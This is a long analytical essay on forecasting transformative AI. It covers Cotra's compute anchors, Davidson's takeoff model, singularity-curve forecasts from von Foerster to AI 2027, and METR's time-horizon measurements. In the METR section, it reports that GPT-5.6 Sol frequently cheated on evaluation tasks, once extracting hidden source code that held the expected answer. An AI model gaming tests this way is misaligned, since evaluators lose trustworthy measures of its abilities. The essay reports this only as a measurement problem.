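Cotra's curve estimates the probability that the computation needed for transformative AI will be affordable by a given year. As a forecast of when transformative AI will arrive, she expected it to be too high for the first few years, when data, testing or regulation could hold developers back, and too low for the last decades of the century, because someone would probably have found another way to build it by then.

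Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute put superforecasters' answers from a 2022 tournament into Cotra's model, leaving her estimate of the computation required unchanged, and got a noticeably later curve. It gave about a 3% chance that enough computation would be affordable by 2030, 20% by 2050, 35% by 2070 and 61% by 2100. These chances were lower than Cotra's largely because the superforecasters disagreed with her about how fast prices would fall. Yet when the institute asked the tournament's superforecasters directly, their median chance was 13% for AGI by 2070 and 3.8% for a year with more than 15% world economic growth by then. Either they thought that enough computation would often not lead to AGI, or their answers were inconsistent.

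### Whether the brain is evidence at all

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first to write at length about the dangers of advanced AI, argued in 2021 that the anchors have no bearing on when AGI will arrive, because brains and computers use computation in such different ways that the amount one needs is no guide to the amount the other needs. He compared this to predicting AGI from energy use. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody should have expected AGI as soon as engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts.

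*Bio Anchors*, a 2022 review of the dispute by the blogger Scott Alexander, treats this as one of Yudkowsky's two most persuasive arguments. The other is that unpredictable paradigm changes are more realistic than steady improvement in algorithms. Alexander thought both arguments mostly made the date more uncertain. Yudkowsky went further and claimed Cotra's date was too late, since a new paradigm could make AI much easier to build.

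The record of similar forecasts gives him some support. Moravec's dates of 2010 and 2040 both came from comparing computers with the brain. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) notes that Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg used the same approach in about 2000 to predict AGI in the late 2020s. The same method has therefore produced dates decades apart, although Kurzweil and Legg may turn out to be close.

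Defenders of the report reply that Cotra never claimed to know how developers would build transformative AI. They say she estimated the computing power needed for an unusually brute-force method, training one giant model, and that any cleverer method would bring the date forward. Epoch AI suggests reading the result as a "soft upper bound" on the date. Anyone who reads it this way concedes a good deal to Yudkowsky, because an upper bound of 2050 is compatible with AI arriving much sooner, as he expected, and gives no reason to treat 2050 as the best guess.

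Defenders also argue that during this century, available computing power will go from too little to run a brain-sized model to more than even conservative estimates say training requires. If so, much of the probability of arrival belongs in this century whichever anchor is right, but the argument does little to help choose between 2035 and 2065.

Forecasts have since moved earlier, as Yudkowsky expected, but not for the reason he proposed. Scott Alexander, in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), points out that progress since 2020 has come from giant data centres and from better techniques whose effect researchers can express as a multiple of computation. This is good evidence that computation drives progress, but much weaker evidence that the brain is a guide to how much computation is needed. Alexander thinks the anchors fit well with how far AI has come and how far it "subjectively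 feels" from the goal, but that feeling is not a measurement, and nobody can check the estimated requirement until someone meets it.

### What Davidson added in 2023

In Cotra's model, people do all the research. Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), also written for Open Philanthropy, has AI do some of it. Davidson uses Cotra's method to estimate the computing power required, but he also asks how long it will take to get from AI that can readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that can do all of them.

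Davidson's best guess was that the second stage needs 10,000 times as much effective computation as the first. As effective computation grows between the two stages, AI can do a larger share of tasks, including research on chips and algorithms. The extra research makes effective computation grow faster, which automates more tasks. He simulated this loop with a semi-endogenous growth model, in which progress depends on research effort and becomes harder as the easy discoveries run out. In his default settings, doubling the effort put into software makes it about 2.4 times as efficient (1.25 doublings).

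At Cotra's long-run rate of 2.5-fold a year, a 10,000-fold increase would take ten years. In Davidson's model, it takes about three years, and significantly superhuman AI follows within another year, according to *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*. The period is shorter because of the feedback loop and the surge of investment he expects once companies see how much AI could earn.

According to Alexander, the new calculation moved the median from 2053 to 2043. Leaving out the feedback cannot explain why AI has developed faster than Cotra expected, because in his view self-improvement had barely begun to have effects by early 2026. (METR's November report on Anthropic suggests that it has begun since.)

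### The retrospective evidence

Cotra had revised her view by 2022. Convergence Analysis, a research group that compared many forecasts, lists her new probabilities as 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036, 50% by 2040 and 60% by 2050.

Alexander writes that a date in the 2050s "no longer seems plausible". Transformative AI has not arrived, so he is comparing that date with newer forecasts, and those don't all agree with him. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts still gave a conditional median of 2050 in June 2026. The growth of the inputs is easier to check, and for this Alexander uses a report card on Davidson's model that John Crox published in February 2025 using Epoch AI's data. The next table shows yearly growth factors. Cotra's column is derived from her long-run halving times, and Davidson's figure for physical computation from his model's default settings.

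| Yearly growth factor | Cotra | Davidson | Crox, from Epoch AI's data | Alexander, from Epoch AI's data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical computation in the largest training run | 1.9 | 1.9 | 4–5 | 3.6 |
| Algorithms | 1.3 | 1.3 | 3 | 3.0 |
| Effective computation | 2.5 | 2.5 | 12 | 10.7 |

Alexander considers Cotra and Davidson close on spending and price. He notes that both ignored the growing length of training runs, but he attributes most of the error to algorithms, which improved by 200% a year instead of 30%. The table supports a weaker version of this claim. Effective computation grew about 4.3 times as much per year as Cotra's long-run rates imply, with algorithms accounting for a factor of 2.3 and physical computation for a factor of 1.9. This comparison is still a little unfair to Cotra, because she expected spending to rise faster than her long-run rate until 2025.

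Crox's results also point to more than one cause. Updating the growth rates in Davidson's model moved full automation of the economy from 2040 to late 2034. Separately, Crox estimated that the AI systems of 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, which lowered the requirement for full automation from 10³⁶ operations to 2 × 10³² (both with 2022 algorithms) and moved the date from 2040 to 2032. The two changes together gave late 2028. But the 2.5% was a judgement within a plausible range of 1% to 10%, so half of the correction depends on an input as uncertain as the ones it replaced.

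Holding growth in physical computation at 3.6-fold a year isolates the effect of algorithms. With Cotra's figure of 1.3-fold a year for algorithmic progress, effective computation grows 4.7-fold a year, and a gap of 12 orders of magnitude, from GPT-3's 10²³ operations to 10³⁵, closes in about 18 years. With 3.0-fold, effective computation grows 10.7-fold a year and the gap closes in about 12 years. The table repeats this calculation for each anchor, without Cotra's limits on growth.

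| Anchor | Orders of magnitude above GPT-3 | Years at 2.5-fold | Years at 4.7-fold | Years at 10.7-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 5 | 13 | 7 | 5 |
| Neural network, short horizon | 9 | 23 | 13 | 9 |
| Genome | 10 | 25 | 15 | 10 |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 11.5 | 29 | 17 | 11 |
| Neural network, long horizon | 14 | 35 | 21 | 14 |
| Evolution | 18 | 45 | 27 | 17 |

Faster growth brings every date forward and makes the choice of anchor matter less. The lowest and highest anchors are about 33 years apart at 2.5-fold annual growth but only 13 years apart at 10.7-fold. An error in the growth rate compounds every year. Raising the assumed annual improvement in algorithms from 1.3-fold to 3.0-fold shortens the time needed to close a gap of 12 orders of magnitude as much as lowering the computing requirement more than 10,000-fold.

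These calculations assume that the growth will continue, but it may not. Crox expected physical computation to grow more slowly after about 2030, when the next generation of data centres would cost each leading company hundreds of billions of dollars.

### How fast algorithms improve

Cotra acknowledged that this input was weak. In a passage that Alexander reprints, she wrote, "I have done very little research into algorithmic progress trends." Her main source was Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown's work, presented in OpenAI's *AI and efficiency*. They retrained six image-recognition models dating from 2012 to 2019 and recorded how much computation each needed to match AlexNet, a network from 2012. The 2019 model needed 44 times less than AlexNet itself. The requirement had halved about every 16 months, a 1.7-fold improvement each year.

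Cotra then slowed this rate to a halving every two to three years. She reasoned that researchers could improve directly on a narrow, well-defined benchmark, but that nobody can yet measure progress towards a transformative model, which might also need separate advances in vision, language and movement. She said there was "massive room for judgment" in how far to adjust. The adjustment was in the wrong direction, but it accounted for the smaller part of the error. If she had kept the rate at 1.7, with physical computation at 3.6, the 12-order gap would close in about 15 years, compared with 18 years at her slower rate and 12 years at 3.0.

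The rest of the error came from the benchmark. Matching a 2012 network was an easy target by 2019. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* explains that early models can reach an easy target with a little more computation, so better algorithms seem to have contributed little. If the target is hard, early models might need an arbitrarily large amount of computation, so better algorithms seem to account for nearly all the progress. The choice of target can change the estimated rate of algorithmic progress by about a factor of ten.

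Newer estimates of how fast the required computation falls are higher but no more certain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reports that almost all the evidence suggests the training computation needed for a given capability falls several-fold each year, and possibly tenfold or more. But the data are limited, and relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could change some estimates by a factor of nearly ten. Rohin Shah, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, used to think the cost of catching up with an existing capability fell about threefold a year. After seeing estimates from benchmark scores, which he considered somewhat too high, he raised his own to between tenfold and about thirtyfold a year.

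| Estimate | Yearly factor for algorithms | Years to close a 12-order gap (physical computation at 3.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | 1.3 | 18 |
| OpenAI, AlexNet target | 1.7 | 15 |
| Epoch AI, as Alexander uses it | 3.0 | 12 |
| Shah, catching up with existing capabilities | 10–30 | 6–8 |

The last row probably does not belong in Cotra's model. Shah's estimate measures how quickly it becomes cheap to repeat what the best systems could already do. This happens partly through distillation, in which developers train a new model on an older model's outputs. Cotra's model requires the rate at which new capabilities become achievable, which can be different.

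A more serious problem with replacing 1.3 by 3.0 and changing nothing else is that the computing requirement also depends on how hard the target is. Algorithms may seem to improve faster on harder targets because older algorithms would need enormous amounts of computation to reach them. A transformative model is a very hard target, so with the algorithms of 2020 it might have needed far more than 10³⁵ operations. A forecaster who raises the rate of algorithmic progress for this reason should also raise the requirement, which would cancel some of the effect. The 12-year figure is therefore probably too short as a correction of Cotra's model, though nobody knows by how much.

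Cotra put most of her effort into estimating the computing power required, and gave it a distribution 13 orders of magnitude wide. She used single halving times for computing prices and for the computing power needed as algorithms improve. *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* objects that these should have been distributions too, since the published probabilities don't include uncertainty about them. Algorithmic progress got the least research time of the model's four main components, but even a crude sensitivity analysis in 2020 would have shown that it deserved far more.

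Better research on that input might still not have produced a better date. With a value of 3.0 for algorithms and Cotra's other long-run rates, the medium-horizon anchor gives 2035. Surveys of AI researchers at the time put human-level AI at around 2060, and a forecaster who found 2035 hard to believe could have moved some weight to the higher anchors until the date looked reasonable. Because the weights were a matter of judgement, nothing in the model would have prevented this.

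## Growth curves that reach infinity on a fixed date

Cotra and Davidson had to estimate how much computation AI would need before they could forecast when it would arrive. Other forecasters extend a growth curve instead. Some of these curves become so steep that they reach infinity on a particular date (a finite-time singularity). Such a curve passes every possible target by that date, so a forecaster can give a date even with little idea of what the target should be.

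### Von Foerster's doomsday equation

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, in *Doomsday* (1960), applied such a curve to the world's population. They calculated that the population would approach infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026, if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years. That date has passed, and the population is a little over 8 billion. Von Foerster did not really believe the prediction, according to Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D.*

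In exponential growth, a population N grows by the same percentage every year. Von Foerster and colleagues let the percentage rise with the population, on the grounds that people interact and copy each other's innovations:

dN/dt = s × N^(1+B)

Here s sets the pace, and B sets how strongly growth responds to size. If B is zero, growth is exponential. If B is above zero, the solution is:

N = (s × B × time left)^(−1/B)

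Willms reports in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that the 1960 paper used 24 population estimates for dates between the year 0 and 1958, and that the best-fitting B was about 1. With B equal to 1, the population is a constant divided by the time left until the singularity, so it doubles whenever that time halves. Starting from 2.7 billion in 1960, this gives 5.4 billion in 1993, 10.8 billion in 2010 and 66 trillion on the day before the singularity.

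Superexponential growth does not always reach infinity on a fixed date. If successive doublings take 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the total time grows without limit, so the quantity is finite on every date. But if each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time of the one before, infinitely many doublings take only a finite time, and the quantity reaches infinity at the end of it.

The equation predicted the world's population well for a while. Willms notes that in 1994, halfway to doomsday, the population was above the predicted level. It fell below the curve around 2000, according to the blog post *End of the world in 2026?*, which also gets a reasonable fit with a doomsday near 2100. But the population growth rate had peaked in 1968, at 2.1% a year. By 1994 the equation required 3%, which the world's population has never reached. Someone who compared only the size of the population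 with the curve in 1994 would have thought the equation still worked, a quarter of a century after growth began to slow.

### Roodman's model of world output

In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), written for Open Philanthropy, David Roodman applied a similar equation to gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. He chose output over population because he thought it a better measure of the capacity to innovate. His data run from 10,000 BCE, when output was $1.6 billion (4 million people living on $400 a year each, in 1990 dollars), to 2019, when it was $73.6 trillion.

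He added randomness, since plagues, wars and inventions have all disturbed the course of growth. In the informal version that he gives in his technical paper, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), the model is:

growth rate of y = s × y^B + δ + ε

Here y is world output, δ is a constant rate of depreciation or appreciation, and ε is a random shock at each instant. Each shock affects all later output because growth depends on the current level of output. In one of 20 simulated histories starting in 10,000 BCE, output reaches infinity by 3000 BCE, while in others it is still finite in 5000 CE.

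Roodman's preferred estimate of B is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. At that value, if we ignore δ and the shocks, each doubling of output takes about 32% less time than the one before. The actual history mostly lies between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulated histories. Starting from 2019, the model gives a median date of 2047 for output becoming infinite, with a 95% range of 16 years either side, and a chance of about 1 in 10⁶⁹ that it never does. Roodman had hoped that randomness would make infinite output possible but not inevitable.

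That tiny probability is conditional on the equation being right. Roodman's ranges cover the randomness of history and the uncertainty in his parameter estimates, but not the possibility that the model has the wrong structure. If a forecaster gives even a 1% chance to a structure without a singularity, the probability that output stays finite is about 1%, and the 10⁻⁶⁹ adds almost nothing to it.

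Roodman also tested the model by fitting it to the data before a given date and comparing its predictions with the next observation. Output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the predictions, and in 1870 and 1913 it was above the 90th. All four observations since 1990 were low relative to the predictions. If the model were correct, the percentiles would be spread evenly and each would be unrelated to the last. He concluded that 19th-century growth broke with the past, and that recent growth has been slower and steadier than one would expect from earlier history.

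Still, the equation has a basis in economic theory. Standard growth models treat the economy as a factory that combines labour, capital, skills and technology. Suppose all four start at 1 unit and produce 1 unit of output. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology as well doubles it again, to 4. If the economy reinvests at the same rate, each input then rises by 4 units, from 2 to 6, and output rises ninefold to 36. Growth speeds up because output funds technology, which makes all the other inputs more productive. The economist Robert Solow avoided this in his influential model by having technology improve at a fixed rate that output does not affect. Roodman argues that steady growth appears in such models only because economists assume it.

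This is a fair reason not to treat steady growth as the default, but it does not justify the 2047 date. Before 1800 most people lived barely above subsistence, so the early output figures mostly reflect population. Much of the evidence for B therefore comes from a time when more output led to more people, who produced more ideas. In the past century, people have become richer and had fewer children. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* argues that in the most plausible models, where new ideas get harder to find, growth accelerates only if rising output also raises the population. AI that could do research might restore the link between output and new ideas, since output can pay for more AI. The forecast would then depend on when such AI arrives, which Roodman's data cannot show.

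Roodman takes the infinities as a sign of the direction of growth. Real innovations take time to spread, and a version of his factory model that moves in finite steps produces very large numbers but never infinite ones. When he let growth use up natural resources, output shot up and then collapsed. He concluded that the world economy may be less stable than the last two centuries suggest, and that AI is the most plausible route to another growth explosion.

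### The AI 2027 curve

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story about AI becoming superintelligent, along with a statistical model of when this might begin. The model forecasts the arrival of a "superhuman coder", an AI as productive as an AI company would be if it had 30 times as many coders, each as good as its current best coder and 30 times as fast.

The simpler of the model's two versions extends METR's trend in time horizons from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of ten years, and his co-author Nikola Jurkovic thought a month and a half would do. Lifland put 45% of his probability on a superexponential curve in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The project described the curve in words, and titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), worked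 out the equation. (titotal is the pen name of a computational physicist.)

Let T₀ be the length of the first doubling and a the fraction by which each doubling is shorter than the last. The doublings take T₀, T₀(1 − a), T₀(1 − a)² and so on, so n of them take:

t = T₀ × (1 − (1 − a)ⁿ) / a

Solving for n gives the number of doublings by time t:

n = ln(1 − at/T₀) / ln(1 − a)

The horizon H starts at H₀ and doubles n times. Since 2 raised to the power n is the same as (1 − at/T₀) raised to the power ln 2 / ln(1 − a), the curve is:

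H(t) = H₀ × (1 − at/T₀)^(ln 2 / ln(1 − a))

The exponent is negative, so H becomes infinite when the bracket reaches zero, at t = T₀/a. The central estimates were T₀ = 4.5 months and a = 0.1, which put the singularity 45 months after the start, around January 2029. The formula gives meaningless results for later dates. When titotal used it to calculate the horizon in 2030, the result was a complex number.

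T₀/a includes neither the starting horizon nor the target. The next table shows how many months it takes to reach several targets under the central estimates, counting 2,000 hours of work as a year and leaving out the model's other adjustments.

| Target horizon | Doublings 10% shorter each time, from 15 minutes | The same, from 15 nanoseconds | Constant 4.5-month doublings, from 15 minutes | The same, from 15 nanoseconds |
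|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months of work (Jurkovic) | 29 | 44.6 | 45 | 206 |
| 10 years of work (Lifland) | 37 | 44.8 | 73 | 234 |
| 1,000 years of work | 41 | 44.9 | 103 | 264 |
| Infinite | 45 | 45 | never | never |

A Reddit user, mambo-12345, ran the project's code with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds. The most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035. The dates differ so much because only some of the simulations used the superexponential curve. Those still reached a superhuman coder within a few years, while the exponential ones took decades.

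Lifland, Kokotajlo and colleagues replied in late 2025 that such a test should also change the doubling time. If doublings get easier as AI becomes more capable, a much less capable AI should start with much slower doublings, which moves the whole curve to the right. The mathematics supports them, because their curve solves von Foerster's equation with B = 0.15. With s and B unchanged, starting at 15 nanoseconds makes the first doubling last about 16 years and puts the singularity 163 years away.

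This reply explains why the test gives an absurd result, but it doesn't make the original date any better supported. The code did not link the doubling time to the horizon, so the user had to know to change both. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the singularity is 45 months away, no matter how far AI still has to go.

### titotal's other criticisms and the replies

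The model fixed *a*, the fraction by which each doubling time is shorter than the last, at 10% with no uncertainty, although the date of the singularity is very sensitive to it. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the singularity is 90 months away when *a* is 5% and 30 months away when *a* is 15%. titotal could find no reason for choosing 10%. The project publicised the forecast with a graph captioned 15%, which turned out not to come from the model. The project apologised for the graph and found that a separate coding error had distorted it. Lifland had already given *a* a distribution in a May 2025 update, which titotal welcomed.

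titotal also objected to the label "exponential" for the main alternative curve. The model assumes that AI speeds up AI research as it improves, and it applies this speed-up to every curve, so the "exponential" one also accelerates. The project answered that the label refers to progress measured in months of research at 2024 speed, and added a note to say so. This settles the wording, but a reader who took the exponential runs as a cautious extension of METR's trend would have been misled about how much of the forecast relied on acceleration.

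Another criticism came from titotal's backcast, which ran the model backwards to see whether it reproduced the known past. The backcast implied that AI progress was 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022, whereas Jurkovic's own estimate was that AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by 3% to 30%. The backcast also fitted earlier time horizons poorly, especially on the superexponential curve.

The project traced most of this to a bug. The code started with research running at 1.1 times its normal speed and ended, on Lifland's estimate, at 8.5 times. In between, it multiplied the speed by a constant factor at each step, which gives √(1.1 × 8.5), or about 3.1, at the halfway point. Lifland had meant to do this only with the part of the speed above 1, which gives 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5), or about 1.9. When run backwards, the faulty version gave speeds below 1, which would mean that early AI tools had slowed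 research down. Fixing the bug made the median date nine months later. It also made the superexponential curve fit the past much better and the exponential one worse. The project's members admitted that the good fit was partly luck, since they had not run a backcast before publishing.

The model's second version, which its makers preferred, was supposed to start from a curve fitted to scores on RE-Bench, METR's test of AI research engineering. On that curve, AI would match the best human score between early 2026 and early 2027. titotal found that the code instead used ranges the forecasters had entered themselves, September 2025 to January 2031 for Lifland and August 2025 to November 2026 for Jurkovic. The project replied that the fit had informed these ranges and that forecasters should adjust such results by judgement. It agreed that its write-up had been unclear and that the RE-Bench step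 served little purpose, and it dropped the step from its next model.

The RE-Bench curve also needed a maximum score, which the project guessed. When titotal estimated the maximum from the data instead, the fitted curve implied that AI had nearly stopped improving. The project had the better argument here, because METR's reference solutions already scored about twice titotal's estimate. Still, the dispute shows that the data could not determine when AI would match the best human score.

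The project paid titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, $500 each. Correcting all the problems they found, and a few smaller ones, moved Lifland's median in the simpler version from August 2027 to November 2029. The median wait from April 2025 nearly doubled, from 28 months to 55, and the probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%. Lifland and his colleagues point out that 30% is still substantial, and that errors of this size are normal in a young field. Both points are reasonable, but if such errors are normal, the original 55% deserved much less confidence than its precise-looking distribution suggested.

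### The case for superexponential horizons

The project kept the superexponential curve. By late 2025, its members thought 45% had been too low. They agreed with titotal that the recent speed-up in METR's measurements was weak evidence. They also withdrew an argument about companies releasing models sooner after training, which titotal had shown to support the opposite conclusion. Their case now rests on two arguments about what a time horizon is.

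One argument for these curves is that a sufficiently capable AI would have an infinite horizon. The horizon measures tasks by how long people need to do them, so an AI that can reliably do any task people can do, however long, has no upper limit. If such an AI is possible with a finite amount of effective computation, the horizon must reach infinity at some finite point, which an exponential curve never does.

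An AI might succeed at tasks of every length if it could attempt each one many times, even though long tasks offer more chances to fail. Lifland considers human coders who work 100 times as fast as normal, and so could attempt a task 100 times while an ordinary coder attempts it once. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, and the coders can recognise a success, they succeed 87% of the time, which is enough for an 80% horizon. The horizon would be infinite if the chance per attempt never fell much below 2%, but it might fall lower for very long tasks.

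titotal doubts that horizons should become infinite at all, and the original AI 2027 document did not endorse the argument either. But even if it is right, it says nothing about when the curve starts to bend. Growth could stay exponential until shortly before AI surpasses people at every length. The project's members accept this possibility, though they expect the acceleration to begin earlier.

Their other argument is that later doublings should be easier because they rely on skills that carry over from one long task to another. Going from one-minute to two-minute tasks mostly takes more specialised knowledge, while going from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks would mostly take better planning and better correction of mistakes. titotal expects later doublings to be harder for current systems, because they learn from examples, and there are far more examples of short tasks than of long ones.

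Neither argument gives a value for *a*, or a reason why each doubling should be easier than the last by the same fraction. When Lifland wrote down how hard he thought doublings would be at different horizons, he found the curve too aggressive at short horizons compared with long ones. He kept it because he could not find an equally simple curve that fitted his intuitions better.

### What the AI Futures Model changed

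In December 2025 the project replaced the model with the AI Futures Model, which gives the later median mentioned in the introduction. The new model still extends METR's trend with a superexponential curve, but each doubling of the horizon now requires an increase in effective computation instead of a set number of months. Each doubling requires about 8% less of an increase, measured in orders of magnitude, than the one before, so the horizon becomes infinite after a total increase 12.5 times the one the current doubling requires. The date depends on how soon developers reach that total, so slower growth in chips or research staff postpones it.

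With Lifland's central estimates, the old superexponential model forecast the superhuman coder for January 2027, and the new one forecasts it for December 2031. The AI Futures Project breaks down the five-year difference roughly as follows.

| Change | Later by about |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before it can do all the coding | 2 years |
| Computation and research staff grow more slowly | 1 year |
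| Progress requires computation for experiments as well as labour | 1 year |
| New parameter values, mostly for the growth of horizons | 1 year |

The two-year change came partly from the bug and partly from a mistaken assumption. The old model ignored diminishing returns, so AI that doubled research output would have doubled the rate of progress forever. The new model includes diminishing returns, as Davidson's did.

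The new model also treats a second possible singularity as uncertain. Once AI does all the research, its skill at choosing experiments might improve so quickly that each doubling of research speed takes less time than the last, even without more computation. The AI 2027 model assumed that each doubling would take about 70% as long as the one before. With the new central estimates, each doubling takes 20% longer than the one before, and doublings get faster in only 38% of the simulations. Because the new model allows for both outcomes, readers can see how much of its forecast depends on assuming a singularity.

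Several important inputs are still judgements. Nobody has measured the horizon an AI needs to replace a company's coders, and Kokotajlo wonders whether it is a month or 100 years. The shape of the curve matters as much. With his other inputs unchanged, an exponential curve delays the forecast date for the Automated Coder by five years, to 2034. If he also assumes the faster doublings of recent years, about four months each, the date becomes 2030.

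Forecasters then adjust the model's output. In December, Lifland's median from the model was late 2030 and his 90th percentile was 2062. He moved these to mid-2032 and 2085, the dates reported in the introduction, mainly to allow for unknown errors and shortages of training data. By April 2026, his median was back near late 2030. By November, the project's forecasts, which assume no deliberate slowdown, were close to the dates in the original story, where a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027.

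METR's November report on Anthropic concerned the part of the model that had caused the largest delay, namely how much AI would speed up research before automating it. In December 2025, the project had concluded that it had overestimated this speed-up. The speed-up it inferred from METR's report was very unlikely under its August model. If the report is right, it suggests that the replacement model was also overconfident about the speed-up, but in the opposite direction. This doesn't vindicate the AI 2027 model, which had a bug in that calculation.

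### When such a curve is usable

A forecaster can safely use a curve with a singularity if they only use the part well before it. Starting from a 15-minute horizon, the AI 2027 curve takes 18 months to reach eight hours, compared with 22 or 23 months at a constant doubling time. METR's 80% figure of 3.1 hours for Mythos Preview came 13 months after the AI 2027 model appeared. The superexponential curve gives 14 months for that horizon, and a constant doubling time gives 16. Either would have worked as an approximation up to that point, and the agreement is not evidence that horizons will become infinite.

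Close to the singularity, the forecast date depends mostly on the assumed shape of the curve. The curve reaches Lifland's target of ten years at 37 months and infinity at 45. Replacing that target with Jurkovic's, which is 80 times shorter, moves the date by less than eight months, compared with more than two years at a constant doubling time. The target is one of the hardest inputs to estimate, and it has little effect here only because the curve is about to pass every target. The uncertainty has moved into T₀ and a, so the stable date could easily be mistaken for robustness in a sensitivity analysis.

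Such a forecast adds little to its assumptions unless there is independent evidence for the rate at which doublings get faster and for that rate continuing until the target is reached. Von Foerster's equation was based on two thousand years of data, and the rate still did not continue. The AI 2027 model used about six years of data on time horizons and a value of *a* that its makers chose by judgement. It could reasonably show that a superhuman coder by 2027 was possible if doublings kept getting faster at that rate, but not how likely that was, because the forecasters had themselves assigned the 45% probability to the superexponential curve.

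## Whether the data can tell one growth curve from another

METR has tested many more AI models since AI 2027 appeared, and several people have reanalysed its results, so there may now be enough data to choose between growth curves. Whether there is depends first on how METR calculates a time horizon from test results.

### From test results to a trend line

In January 2026 METR released version 1.1 of its test suite, which has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest takes a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. For most tasks, METR pays professionals to do the work and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. If nobody has completed the task, a researcher estimates how long it would take. Each AI model attempts every task several times, and each attempt either passes or fails.

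METR then fits a logistic curve to each model's results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the 50% horizon (the task length at which the model succeeds half the time), and β sets how steeply the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). If β is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. If β is 0.6, it is a tenth, which is about the ratio for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, whose 80% horizon is 70 minutes and 50% horizon is 12 hours.

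Finally, METR plots the logarithm of the leading models' horizons against their release dates and fits a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time. Fitting a straight line on a logarithmic scale assumes that growth is exponential, so this step estimates only the growth rate.

### How few long tasks there are

Version 1.1 has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14, but METR has timed people on only five of them and estimated the rest. On tasks that people had also completed, about 80% of such estimates were within a factor of four of the true length. No task is longer than 30 hours, and METR calls any horizon above 16 hours unreliable.

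Because there are so few long tasks, the estimate of a leading model's horizon depends heavily on how METR analyses the results. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in the fitting procedure, a penalty term that had made the curves too shallow. The correction cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. METR also tried other reasonable analyses, using Opus 4.6, then the leading model, as its main example.

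| Analysis | 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| METR's method after the correction | 12 hours |
| Every attempt at a task under 15 minutes counts as a success | 9 hours |
| Only tasks that METR has kept private | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Adjusted for errors in the task lengths (very uncertain) | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Private tasks only, with the same adjustment | 5 hours 20 minutes |

In the second row, the model's horizon gets shorter even though its results improve. Opus 4.6 occasionally fails very easy tasks, and a logistic curve can fit those failures only by sloping more gently everywhere. A gentler slope reaches 50% at a longer task length, and there are no tasks above 30 hours to constrain it, so removing the failures shortens the horizon. The drop in the third row comes almost entirely from a few AI research tasks in RE-Bench, on which Opus 4.6 did far better than its predecessor.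 Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks.

METR notes that such alternatives generally stay within its confidence intervals, which often extend a factor of two in each direction, and it considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty. But these errors matter a great deal for choosing between growth curves, because they mostly affect the newest models. While an error that doubled every horizon would leave the shape of the trend unchanged, an error in the last few points bends it, and forecasters look for such a bend to distinguish exponential from superexponential growth.

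The problem was worse in June 2026, when METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same set-up. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated the horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
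| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | over 270 hours | – |

Opus 4.6 had reached 12 hours in February. Compared with that result, the first value would mean no progress in more than four months, the second a doubling about every eight weeks, and the third a doubling every month. METR considers none of the three values robust. Based on other benchmarks and the long-term trend, it judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models.

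### Why the doubling time depends on the start date

METR reported three doubling times in January 2026. The older suite gives somewhat different values. The last column shows how long a thousandfold increase in the horizon would take at the newer rates.

| Models released since | Doubling time, older suite | Doubling time, version 1.1 | Thousandfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 197 days | 5.4 years |
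| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 3.6 years |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 2.4 years |

If growth had been exponential at one rate since 2019, the start date would hardly matter. The table therefore suggests that growth has sped up, but it doesn't show how. Doubling times may be getting steadily shorter, as in the AI 2027 model. Or growth may have switched once, around 2024, to a faster exponential rate, in which case there is no reason to expect further acceleration. METR's original paper, in a passage titotal quotes, raised a third possibility, that training models to act as agents could have given a one-time boost, after which growth would slow again.

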